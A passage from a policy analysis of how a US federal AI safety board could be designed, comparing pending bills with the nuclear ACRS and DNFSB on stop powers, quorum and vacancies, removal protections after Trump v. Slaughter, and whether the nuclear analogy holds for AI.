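|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 | Voluntary guidance from the NSA | Developer | Advice |
| S. 2938 | A report to the developer | Developer | Advice, after compulsory testing |
| EU scientific panel | An alert, after which the Commission may act | Provider, unless the Commission restricts the model | Advice to a body with stop power |
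| AI Safety Board bill | Enforcement, if the model breaks a standard | Developer, within the board's standards | Binding standards |
| S. 5616 | A ban, with a second review or an appeal | Under Secretary of Commerce | Stop power |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A corrective order or a block | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Stop power |
| SAFE AI Act | An emergency halt | Secretary of Commerce | Stop power |
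| MONITOR Act | No approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Stop power |

Every American draft that includes the power to stop a product gives that power to an official or a regulator, not to a panel of outside experts. This matches nuclear practice, and for good reason. An official who wrongly stops a product can lose their job, and Congress can demand an explanation, whereas a part-time panel member has less to lose and is harder to hold to account.

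### Cruz's objection and Warner's case

Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which skips the committee stage but fails if a single senator objects. He told reporters that this "probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Cruz objected on 29 September.

Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. He presented AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

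His objection to concentrated power deserves an answer, because the board would write the standards and its own department would presumably help enforce them. Developers would depend heavily on the good judgement of a few people, and a standard that suited one company's methods could shut out its rivals. The summer's export controls on Anthropic had shown how much damage the Commerce Department could do in a few hours without giving reasons.

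But Cruz does not seem to oppose stop power as such. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft that Cruz was then negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Cruz's draft went further than Warner's bill in one respect, because the reported terms of Warner's bill include no power to block a particular model.

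If courts review stop orders, it is difficult to decide what should happen to the model while a case is pending. An order that takes effect immediately can cost a developer weeks of sales if the official was mistaken, but if the government has to convince a judge first, the developer may release the model before the hearing. Wrongly delaying a model is easier to repair than releasing a dangerous one, especially if it has open weights, which nobody can recall. A drafter could meet most of Cruz's concern by letting the order take effect at once and giving the developer a hearing within, say, ten days. The judge would need access to the classified evidence and probably a technical adviser.

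Warner's case was mainly about urgency. He told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every member he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to act. He also warned that if Congress failed on safety, it might miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Schatz doubted that AI companies, which were heading for some of the largest stock market flotations in history, would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. Andy Kim pointed to safety incidents that the companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

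These are strong arguments for a binding law but weaker ones for this particular board. Schatz's point about share prices would support a regulator, a licensing court or strict liability just as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations made the case for a binding law in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further, but did not ask for a board.

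Some Republicans were open to parts of this. In a Washington Post article published the day Cruz blocked the bill, Hawley called for mandatory testing before release, and Thom Tillis talked about certification similar to international quality standards. More Republicans might support a board that can show why it objected to a model, and whose objection a court can review, than one that writes rules for the whole industry.

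### Ten days before release

Suppose a reviewer finds on day 0 that a new model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The testers are not experts in the pathogen, but the model filled in steps they could not find elsewhere, and its safeguards did not stop it. The developer disagrees with the finding and plans to release the model on day 10.

In the ACRS pattern, the board writes to the regulator, whose staff must reply to each recommendation. If the staff disagree with the board, the commissioners decide. None of these steps has a deadline, but the developer cannot release the model without a licence, so it remains unreleased after day 10. If a drafter copied the committee without the licensing law, the developer could release the model despite the board's objection.

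The ordinary DNFSB procedure is far too slow for a model that becomes public on day 10. The board sends a draft recommendation on day 0, and the Secretary has until day 30 to comment. If the board sends and publishes the final version on day 30, the Secretary must accept or reject it by day 75, or by day 120 with an extension.

The board would therefore use the procedure for imminent threats. On day 0 it would write to the Secretary and the President, and the President would decide, with no deadline. The Secretary of Energy runs the weapons plants and can close one after accepting a recommendation, but no Secretary runs a private developer's computers. Unless another law lets the President stop the release, the developer could go ahead with it even if the President accepted the board's advice.

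Under **S. 5061**, the developer had to give the NSA access at least 11 days before the finding, and did so. The NSA shares its guidance with the developer but has no deadline for doing so, and the developer may ignore the guidance. The developer must also enter the model in NIST's registry before release. The AI Risk Board has no duty in the case and might not hear of it. The release on day 10 is legal.

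Under S. 2938, the Energy Department also has no deadline for writing its formal report, but a developer that has joined the programme and supplied everything the department requested can release its model on day 10. An official who wanted more time could ask for more material on day 9, since a developer that withholds requested material is not allowed to release. This would be a poor substitute for the power to stop a release, because the official would have to pretend to want the material as evidence, and a court might recognise the pretence.

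Under S. 5616, if the developer has already sent its notice and test results and the Under Secretary completes the review on day 0, the Under Secretary must notify the developer of the prohibition by day 5. After that, releasing the model is a crime. If the developer requests a second review or an appeal on day 5, it must get an answer by day 95. But if the review is instead still open on day 10, the developer can claim that the bill doesn't require it to wait.

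| System | Who must act, and by when | Can the developer release on day 10? |
|---|---|---|
| ACRS pattern | The regulator decides; no deadline | No, because it has no licence |
| DNFSB, ordinary procedure | Secretary comments by day 30 and answers by day 75 | Yes |
| DNFSB, imminent threat | President decides; no deadline | Yes, unless another law allows a stop |
| S. 5061 | NSA sends voluntary guidance; no deadline | Yes |
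| S. 2938 | Energy Department sends a report; no deadline | Yes, if the developer has cooperated |
| S. 5616 | Under Secretary sends a prohibition by day 5 | No, if the review is complete and the notice is on time |

The finding might also be wrong. Testers can overestimate how useful a model's answers would be in a real laboratory, and the developer may know that the same steps are in a textbook. A developer with a good rebuttal could still lose three months under S. 5616, while under the other two bills the public would depend on the developer to judge the finding fairly, even though it could cost the developer a great deal of money.

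A short automatic hold would suit this case better than any of the six. The board's written finding of a severe risk would suspend the release for 14 days. A named official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, would have to accept or reject the finding in writing within that time. Accepting it would turn the hold into a stop order, which the developer could immediately challenge in court. Rejecting it would end the hold and send the official's reasons to Congress. If the official did neither, the hold would continue for another 14 days and then lapse, with a public notice that the official had not answered.

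The Secretary could overrule the board, which should ease Cruz's worry about its power, but nobody could ignore it. In the example, if the Secretary took the full 14 days to reject the finding, the developer would release its model four days late.

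## How a board loses its members, money or mandate

A hold like that needs a board that can make a finding, and the DNFSB currently can't make a formal one. Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist, has been the only member of the five-seat board since 18 October 2025. Congress has not repealed any of the board's powers, but the board can't use them with the other four seats empty.

### Four empty seats

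GAO reports that the board last had all five members in 2017. It lost its quorum for the first time in October 2023, when a member resigned, and regained it in July 2024, when the Senate confirmed Lee. It lost the quorum again in January 2025, when the chair, Joyce Connery, left. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term that October, according to Nuclear News.

An advocacy post, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), said the board still had one member in August 2026 and blamed both parties for the vacancies. That seems fair, since the board was also short of members throughout Joe Biden's presidency. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), held in November, criticised the White House for not nominating enough members.

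Appointments are slow. The two members serving in mid-2025 told GAO that each had waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had lost nearly two years of hers before she was sworn in. The law allows a second term only if the Senate confirmed the member more than two years into the first, and Lee was confirmed about three months too early to qualify. Her term ends in October 2027. If the President nominated two people now and they also waited more than a year, Lee's term would end before they arrived, and the board would still be one member short of a quorum.

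Congress tried to prevent this. The *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (DNFSB, 2023) gives the President 180 days after a term expires to nominate a successor or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. After that, the President must send another explanation every 90 days until there is a nominee. For Summers's seat, the first deadline fell in April 2026, and the law sets no penalty for missing it. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board had already sent the White House a list of possible nominees.

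The same President and Senate did fill the NRC, which returned to five members in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025) reports. A likely reason is that the administration wants many new reactors and needs the NRC to license them, whereas it doesn't need the DNFSB for anything similar. The board must review the design of a new weapons facility, but by statute its failure to do so may not delay construction, so the administration can leave the seats empty without slowing its projects.

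Departments cope better with vacancies because federal law usually lets an acting official fill in. That law excludes members of boards that run independent agencies, so nobody could temporarily take Connery's or Summers's seat.

### What the board can do without a quorum

The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum. If it has fewer, its statute lets the chair use the board's powers for up to a year, in consultation with another member. To issue a recommendation during that time, the chair must notify the congressional defence committees, wait 30 days and get the other member's agreement.

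This arrangement seems to have worked in the first shortage. In January 2024, when it had only two members, the board issued a recommendation about moving radioactive material around Los Alamos. The site had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a cliff. That recommendation was still the board's latest formal one when GAO reported in September 2025.

In the second shortage, the arrangement stopped working when Summers left in October, because it needs two members. The year would otherwise have run until the end of January 2026. Officials told GAO that the board would also be unable to hold hearings. The statute lets fewer than three members hold them, but a single member needs the board's authorization first, and a board without a quorum may be unable to give it.

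The board's staff of about 110 continue their inspections and technical reviews. Shetty describes a report on the Los Alamos plutonium building that the board published on 10 October 2025, when it had two members. The report found that the Energy Department was putting new capacity ahead of safety infrastructure, and that some of the building's safety assumptions could not be verified. The board can still publish such criticism, but it can't issue recommendations that the Secretary must answer.

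Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. In an April 2026 letter, Lee (2026) complained that in four months the department had supplied only one of the five items in the board's January report to Congress. In July, Lee (2026) reported to Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight of the board's access requests. Energy Department officials had told GAO in 2025 that vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the board. The letters make that claim harder to believe, although the department also resisted the board in 2018, when the board had a quorum.

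### The management failures of 2018

A full board can also work badly. In 2017 the DNFSB's chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish the board. In reports the next year, the National Academy of Public Administration and the NRC's inspector general, who also covers the DNFSB, both traced most of the board's problems to hostility among its members. The board and its staff had lost confidence in each other. In 2017 the agency scored about 39 out of 100 for employee engagement and satisfaction.

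Part of Congress's remedy made the later shortage worse. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress barred members from serving after their terms expired unless their departure would cost the board its quorum. Officials told GAO that this was meant to ensure turnover among members who did not cooperate. Those members have all left. By October 2025 the board had already lost its quorum, so the exception did not apply. Summers could not stay, and the board went from two members to one.

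GAO's 2025 review found that the board's management had improved. The board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from GAO, the inspector general and the Academy, and partly addressed the other five. It had hired an executive director to run daily operations, and members discussed more of their decisions instead of voting separately on paper. The staff score had risen to 70 by 2024.

Some of the remaining problems were administrative. Almost 60 percent of the agency's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review. Its new staffing plan did not specify who would do what or by when. GAO's only new recommendation was to fix the plan, and it now reports that the board expects to finish doing so in fiscal year 2027. Filling the board's seats matters much more, but the board cannot do that itself.

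### The ACRS after Executive Order 14300

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) kept its members but lost part of its work. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on new or noteworthy issues. The NRC interprets that minimum as reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards.

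The administration's reasons were speed and cost. According to the order, the NRC charges applicants by the hour and takes so long that it holds back nuclear power, and only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

Bowen and colleagues found that past ACRS reviews were a small part of the delay. But the committee's average review of 2.5 months for a combined licence would take up about 14 percent of an 18-month process, so the case for shorter reviews gets stronger as the rest of licensing speeds up.

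The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report* (2025), on its December meeting, shows what the committee dropped and what it kept.

| Subject | Committee's decision |
|---|---|
| Guide to testing components in new reactors | No review |
| Plan for less frequent inspection of certain steam generator and pressurizer parts | No review |
| Two Framatome methods for analysing fuel and accidents | No review |
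| Westinghouse method for fuel that stays in the reactor longer | No full review, after a subcommittee meeting |
| Oklo's safety criteria for a reactor without a traditional control room | Get more information from staff, then decide |
| New reactors at Long Mott, Texas, and Clinch River, Tennessee | Review, with a focus on new features |
| Proposed rule for very small reactors | Meeting and letter planned |

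Most of these choices look sensible, and the committee made them itself. The Framatome methods, for example, make small changes to approaches the NRC had already approved. For Long Mott, the NRC's staff drew up their own list of new issues, which was narrower than the draft by committee member Robert Martin. The committee treated the two lists as complementary, so the staff did not set the limits of the review.

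The inspection plan is a harder case. The committee had grounds to call it routine because it builds on earlier research, but it was written for every pressurized water reactor in the country. A test based only on novelty could miss that an error in a familiar method can matter more than a new feature at one plant if the method is used everywhere.

The committee has kept meeting. At least seven members took part in the December session, and they approved a meeting calendar for 2027. But the law sets no minimum number of members, so the Commission could shrink the committee by not replacing members whose terms end.

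Critics worry more about the timing of the cuts. Bowen and colleagues argue that the country may soon build kinds of reactor that the NRC has not licensed in decades, if ever, and that an independent committee can help protect the NRC's decisions from political pressure. The order has also narrowed the committee's work while the NRC is producing an unusual number of rules for it to review. A September letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), cites 27 rulemakings under the order and asks what part the ACRS played in them. The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether anyone has assessed the combined effect on safety.

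### Two boards without statutes

Congress created the ACRS, so an executive order could reduce it but not abolish it. Two boards at the Department of Homeland Security lacked that protection.

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members, who came from government and the technology industry, investigated major cyberattacks to find lessons for others. The board had no subpoena power. In 2023 the department asked Congress to write the board into law with limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

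The board still produced one very critical report, which found in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a break-in by Chinese hackers who read American officials' email, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft accepted the findings. Later that year the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies.

The AI Safety and Security Board came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Department of Homeland Security announced its 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and did not review models. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out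 voluntary responsibilities for developers, infrastructure operators and others.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department's acting secretary issued a memo ending all memberships on its advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources and the need to put national security first. Both boards lost their members, and the Salt Typhoon investigation stopped.

The case against the AI board was reasonable, since several members were advising the government on products they sold. It is harder to dismiss the Cyber Safety Review Board as a waste of resources, because it was in the middle of investigating a serious foreign attack. CAISI also had no statute, but it survived the same change of government under a new name, perhaps because it had its own staff and developers wanted its tests.

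### The law on dismissing members

A board created by statute still depends on its members keeping their jobs. For 91 years, under *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026).

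Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the ruling covers officers of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court did not let Trump dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

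A federal AI board that writes binding standards or stops releases would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress could not protect its members from dismissal. The case for protecting members of a board that only gives advice may be stronger. It is unclear whether Congress could protect members of a body like the DNFSB, which can issue subpoenas and impose reporting duties on a cabinet secretary. The ruling probably changes little for the DNFSB itself, because its statute has no clause limiting removal.

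The President has less direct control over the ACRS, because the NRC appoints its members. But DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reads the Supreme Court's decision as covering the heads of most independent regulatory agencies. A President who can dismiss NRC commissioners can pressure the people who choose the committee.

Dismissals can also leave a board without a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with one.

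State boards differ because *Slaughter* is about the President's powers under the federal Constitution. California's SB 1047 could have protected its board's members from dismissal, but it included no such protection.

### Clauses that help a board survive

Since a federal drafter can't rely on job protection, other clauses have to do more of the work. All of them have costs.

Fixed terms are still useful because they show when a seat is due to be filled. They should come with holdover, which lets members stay until their successors arrive. With holdover, Summers could have remained and the DNFSB would have two members. But holdover also keeps bad members in place, and it lets a President who likes the current board keep it by not nominating anyone. Limiting holdover to 18 months would reduce both problems and still leave time for a slow confirmation. Each new member could also get a full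 term from the day they start. That would have given Lee five years, but terms would gradually become less evenly staggered, and one President could get several appointments at once.

A quorum should be a majority of the members currently serving, with a minimum of two. Two members, perhaps both from the same party, could then speak for a board of five, and officials might take them less seriously. The law could limit what a board that small can do. A single member could be enough to start the 14-day hold described earlier, because the Secretary could still overrule the finding. The statute should give staff the power to require information, so that this power doesn't depend on what a departing chairman delegates.

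The law also needs a provision for a board with no members, since no quorum rule can help in that case. It could require developers to wait until the board has members again. That would give them a strong reason to press the President for nominations, but it would punish them for a vacancy they did not cause. A better choice is to pass the review to a named substitute, such as a panel chosen by the National Academies. The substitute would know less about recent cases, but the administration would gain much less by leaving the board empty.

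Duties written as "shall" in a statute protect a board's mandate. In 2025 the ACRS kept its reviews of new reactors because the Atomic Energy Act requires them. Reviews that only a regulation requires, such as those for licence renewals, are easier to remove. But compulsory duties are also rigid, and in its early years the committee had to review even minor licence amendments. A drafter should make the important reviews compulsory and let the board decline the rest.

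Fees can make a board less dependent on yearly budgets. Congress has to authorise the DNFSB's funding every year, and about two-thirds of its budget goes on pay and benefits, so a large cut would soon force it to lose staff. But hourly fees are open to the criticism in Executive Order 14300 that a regulator earns more by working slowly. A yearly charge based on a developer's revenue rather than hours worked would avoid this. The board would still rely on a handful of companies for its income, and Congress would have to let it spend the money without a new appropriation each year.

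A board that reports directly to Congress can tell it about the board's own decline. The DNFSB must report every year on unresolved safety problems. It must also write to the defence committees within ten days of the President's budget to certify that the requested money is enough, and send Congress a copy of any legislative proposal it makes to the White House. Reporting to Congress may annoy the department the board has to work with. It also achieves little if Congress does nothing, and so far Lee's reports have not led to a quorum.

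The AI drafts contain some of these safeguards, but none combines them well.

| Draft | What would help it last | How it could stop working |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's board | Three appointing offices; yearly rules that need its approval | Appointers could dismiss members at will or leave seats empty |
| S. 5061's AI Risk Board | Terms of up to three years; members from five federal bodies | The Commerce Secretary could remove members by restricting their access to secrets; no duty to report to Congress |
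| S. 5616's review office | One head, so no quorum problem | The office could choose not to review models |
| S. 2938's testing programme | Compulsory testing; a 90-day deadline to set it up; a plan for Congress | The Energy Secretary could run it with too few staff |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act | A statute; fees; authorised funding from 2027 to 2029 | The Commerce Secretary would choose the director, with no fixed term in the published summary |

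Under SB 1047, the legislature would have appointed four of the board's nine members. If the Governor had appointed nobody, those four would not have been a majority, and the board probably could not have approved anything, including the first audit rules.

The newest federal drafts (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) give their powers to the Commerce Department. When the head of an office there leaves, an acting official can usually keep it open. But an open office can still do very little, so these bills need firm duties and deadlines more than a quorum rule.

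The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would govern the AI Risk Board in S. 5061, ends most advisory committees after two years unless the government renews them or another law sets a different lifespan. S. 5061 still needs to be checked against this limit. Any bill that creates a permanent board under the act should expressly exempt it.

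## Whether the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Clauses that keep a board alive matter only if AI needs a nuclear-style board in the first place. The argument for borrowing one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure involving a frontier model could be catastrophic.
2. The companies that build these models have reasons to understate the risk.
3. Independent experts can find faults that builders and regulators miss.
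4. The nuclear boards show that a standing panel of such experts works.
5. Therefore AI should have a standing safety board.

### Testing the argument

People agree less about the first premise than they did about nuclear danger after 1945. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites several scholars who point out that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite governments about the risk. But Congress did not wait for a reactor disaster before it wrote the ACRS into law in 1957, 22 years before the accident at Three Mile Island. AI may even be more dangerous than nuclear power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of their models, leaves nuclear power out of its main comparisons on the grounds that harm from reactor accidents is usually more localized than harm from toxic chemicals that get into air and water, and that AI has more in common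 with the chemicals.

The second premise seems at odds with some of what developers do. In September 2026 OpenAI backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require the largest companies to undergo independent audits. It had never supported such a federal mandate before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer would also suffer badly if its own model caused a disaster. But *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, explains why good intentions may not be enough. Competition pushes companies to skimp on safety, and a company collects the rewards of a risky release while the public bears most of the risk. A company that goes bankrupt after a disaster loses only what it was worth. Some developers may also exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because danger suggests power, and an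 independent board would be useful in those cases too.

The third premise is that experts can be independent. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman doubts this after looking at an American bomb test that exposed a Japanese fishing boat to fallout and at Chernobyl's contamination of British hill farms. Waldman concludes that social, political and economic biases always affect expert advice in politics.

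A board's members don't need to be free of bias, as long as they don't share the builder's biases. In 1937 an American drug company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. After doctors reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association became the first to test the medicine for toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that the laboratory found a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. The outside chemists may have been no better than the company's, but they checked whether the medicine was poisonous, which the company had not done.

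An independent board's tests can still be inaccurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A board that relied on the same poor tests as the developer would miss the same faults.

The fourth premise is the weakest. American reactors have had an advisory committee, a licensing agency and resident inspectors at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the committee contributed to their safety record. Severe accidents are also so rare that years without one reveal little about how likely they are. Downer and Ramana (2020) go further in *Empires built on sand*, calling reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible. If they are right, a board could approve reactors for decades without anyone knowing whether its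 judgement was good.

Regulators also learned a great deal from accidents that the committee had not prevented. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire safety rules in 1980. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant and began to calculate the probabilities of particular accidents. The committee also did not save its first host agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, the journalist Peter Fairley writes that Congress created the NRC in 1974 after pro-nuclear bias had brought down the Commission. By then the ACRS had been advising the Commission under its statute for 17 years. Fairley thinks that the NRC has now adopted a pro-nuclear stance of its own.

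The record supports the narrower claim that nuclear boards have sometimes caught specific faults that designers had accepted. That is a decent reason to build an AI safety board, but it gives no reason to expect the board to stop an agency from favouring its industry.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because another institution might do the job better. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all federal agencies for useful models. Their list includes the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the office that licenses commercial space launches. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law should not try to keep up with new technologies, partly because of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator.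 Capture is a danger for any board with seats for developers' employees. But general law, such as negligence law, mostly applies after harm has occurred, and courts cannot reverse some harms, such as an epidemic.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear experience to say something about governing AI, and sorted them by the problem they address:

- how governments handled nuclear technology in its first years
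- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Only the domestic group is directly relevant to a safety board, and it is small and fairly new. Hatz cites seven works in this group, on subjects such as risk management, liability and incident reporting, while ten works discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Hatz's discussion mentions neither the ACRS nor the DNFSB, so drafters who want to copy them have little scholarship to use. The domestic works draw instead on the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, and Hatz finds these works quite optimistic.

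Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can be useful even when the things compared are not closely alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe rivalry over AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. The differences between the two technologies can be informative too. For example, scholars who asked why an "IAEA for AI" would struggle to monitor software concluded that governments might do better to control the chips.

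The ACRS is instructive in the same way, because it relies on a licensing decision that an AI board would lack. But Hatz's defence justifies studying nuclear institutions, not copying them. If similarities and differences are both instructive, the analogy alone can't settle whether an AI board should adopt a particular feature, so each feature needs its own argument.

Hatz also collects critics' reasons for rejecting the comparison. Kaushik objects that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, and Klyman and Piliero make the same objection. Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private groups do much of the research. Sepasspour stresses AI's fast and uncertain development, and Boudreaux and colleagues stress the disagreement about its risks.

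These objections are stronger against arms treaties than against a domestic board. A board would mostly review companies that announce their own models, and private companies also own most American power reactors. The breadth of AI is a more serious problem, because a reactor has one main use and nobody can list every use of a general model. Limiting the law to a few named harms, as SB 1047 did, is a workable answer.

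Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, ask which parts of nuclear and aviation regulation to keep for AI. A basic assumption of both is that engineers design a reactor or an aircraft deliberately, so an inspector can compare it with a written rule. They argue that deep learning, the method behind current models, undermines this assumption because a model's behaviour emerges unpredictably from training, and regulators cannot directly analyse it or audit it against a rule in the same way.

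Judge and colleagues would still keep the expert agency, which they think has succeeded in both industries. They recommend consolidated authority, licensing, compulsory disclosures about training data and modelling, and the ability to intervene quickly. Hatz also cites them for the idea of setting acceptable levels of risk in advance. Their most ambitious recommendation is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. For today's opaque models, they want regulators to contain the risks while researchers work on provably safe designs.

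A licensing regulator would have to approve or refuse models on evidence that falls well short of proof, and two competent teams could read that evidence differently. A second opinion is therefore more useful than it is for a routine reactor. So the difference that Judge and colleagues describe strengthens the case for some kind of expert review, even though it weakens the nuclear comparison.

### Differences that affect the design

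There is no settled science of model behaviour, which affects what a board should ask for. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites American nuclear regulation as an example of a rule-based system, in which operators follow the NRC's regulations and detailed guidelines to obtain a licence. An AI board would have no comparable rulebook. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests borrowing the safety case, a structured argument from the developer that a training run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plants need similar documents. A safety case suits a board that doesn't fully understand a model, because members can still spot a missing step in the argument.

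The July FRONTIER Act would instead have private assessors propose their own methods when they apply for a licence, and lose the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. AI also differs from reactors less than it seems to. Physicists understand chain reactions very well, but that understanding isn't enough to predict how often several rare failures will happen together.

Models change much faster than reactors, which affects when a review starts and whether it ever ends. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an extra assessment after a "substantial modification". But the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. A developer that trained the same product further and made it much better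 at hacking could argue that the deployment had not changed. The definition should also cover significant changes in what the model can do.

The lack of a licence affects a board's authority. The ACRS reviews work that a regulator has to do anyway. After September's accord, Duball reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major AI developers, but the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator. A small clause in the July FRONTIER Act also comes close to the ACRS arrangement, calling for procedures to form expert panels on specific catastrophic risks. The panels would advise the Under Secretary on whether to issue or revoke assessors' licences, not on the models. A drafter could make the panels permanent and let them read the assessment reports as well.

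A company's internal use of an AI system affects what information a board should be entitled to see and when it should review the system. Nuclear law offers a precedent that AI law could follow. As *AI Behind Closed Doors* explains, a company needs the NRC's permission to build and run even a test reactor. An aircraft maker needs permission for a test flight and must keep the aircraft within designated areas. Both requirements apply before the product reaches the public. The first challenge that *Certified Safe* lists for an approval system is unauthorised deployment, including deployment inside the company.

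Under the July FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. For the very largest developers, the private assessor's work and its access to staff and systems would also cover internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use, or even development, in an emergency. A bill that creates a public board could copy all of these provisions.

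Finally, a few companies hold most of the computing power and employ many of the best experts, which makes the industry easier to oversee. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten big companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear-related exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield adds that the argument would weaken if better algorithms let smaller companies catch up.

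The same concentration makes it harder to staff a board and affects its membership, pay and equipment. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay experts more than the usual civil service rates, and Warner's S. 5061 would set up a secure test-bed under the NSA's control. Neither measure would give a board its own experts or computing power.

### Private assessors or a public board

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think that licensed private assessors suit AI better than a public body. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. Private firms can match the salaries that developers pay, hire quickly and change their tests without new legislation. They also don't need Senate confirmations to keep a quorum.

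The Federation of American Scientists adds a constitutional argument. It thinks two Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies: *Slaughter*, on dismissals, and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 ruling that ended the courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Private auditors under government supervision could therefore be less exposed to political pressure than an agency. This is a good point, but under the July bill the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes the licences, so a White House that wanted lenient assessors could work through that office.

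The main worry is that each developer chooses its own assessor. The July bill requires a very large developer to "retain" a licensed organization, so the developer can pick any firm on the list and presumably switch later. A company could get an easier assessment without bribery by hiring the firm with the mildest reputation, which would give other firms a reason to be lenient too. Similarly, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as they work and verification is truly independent.

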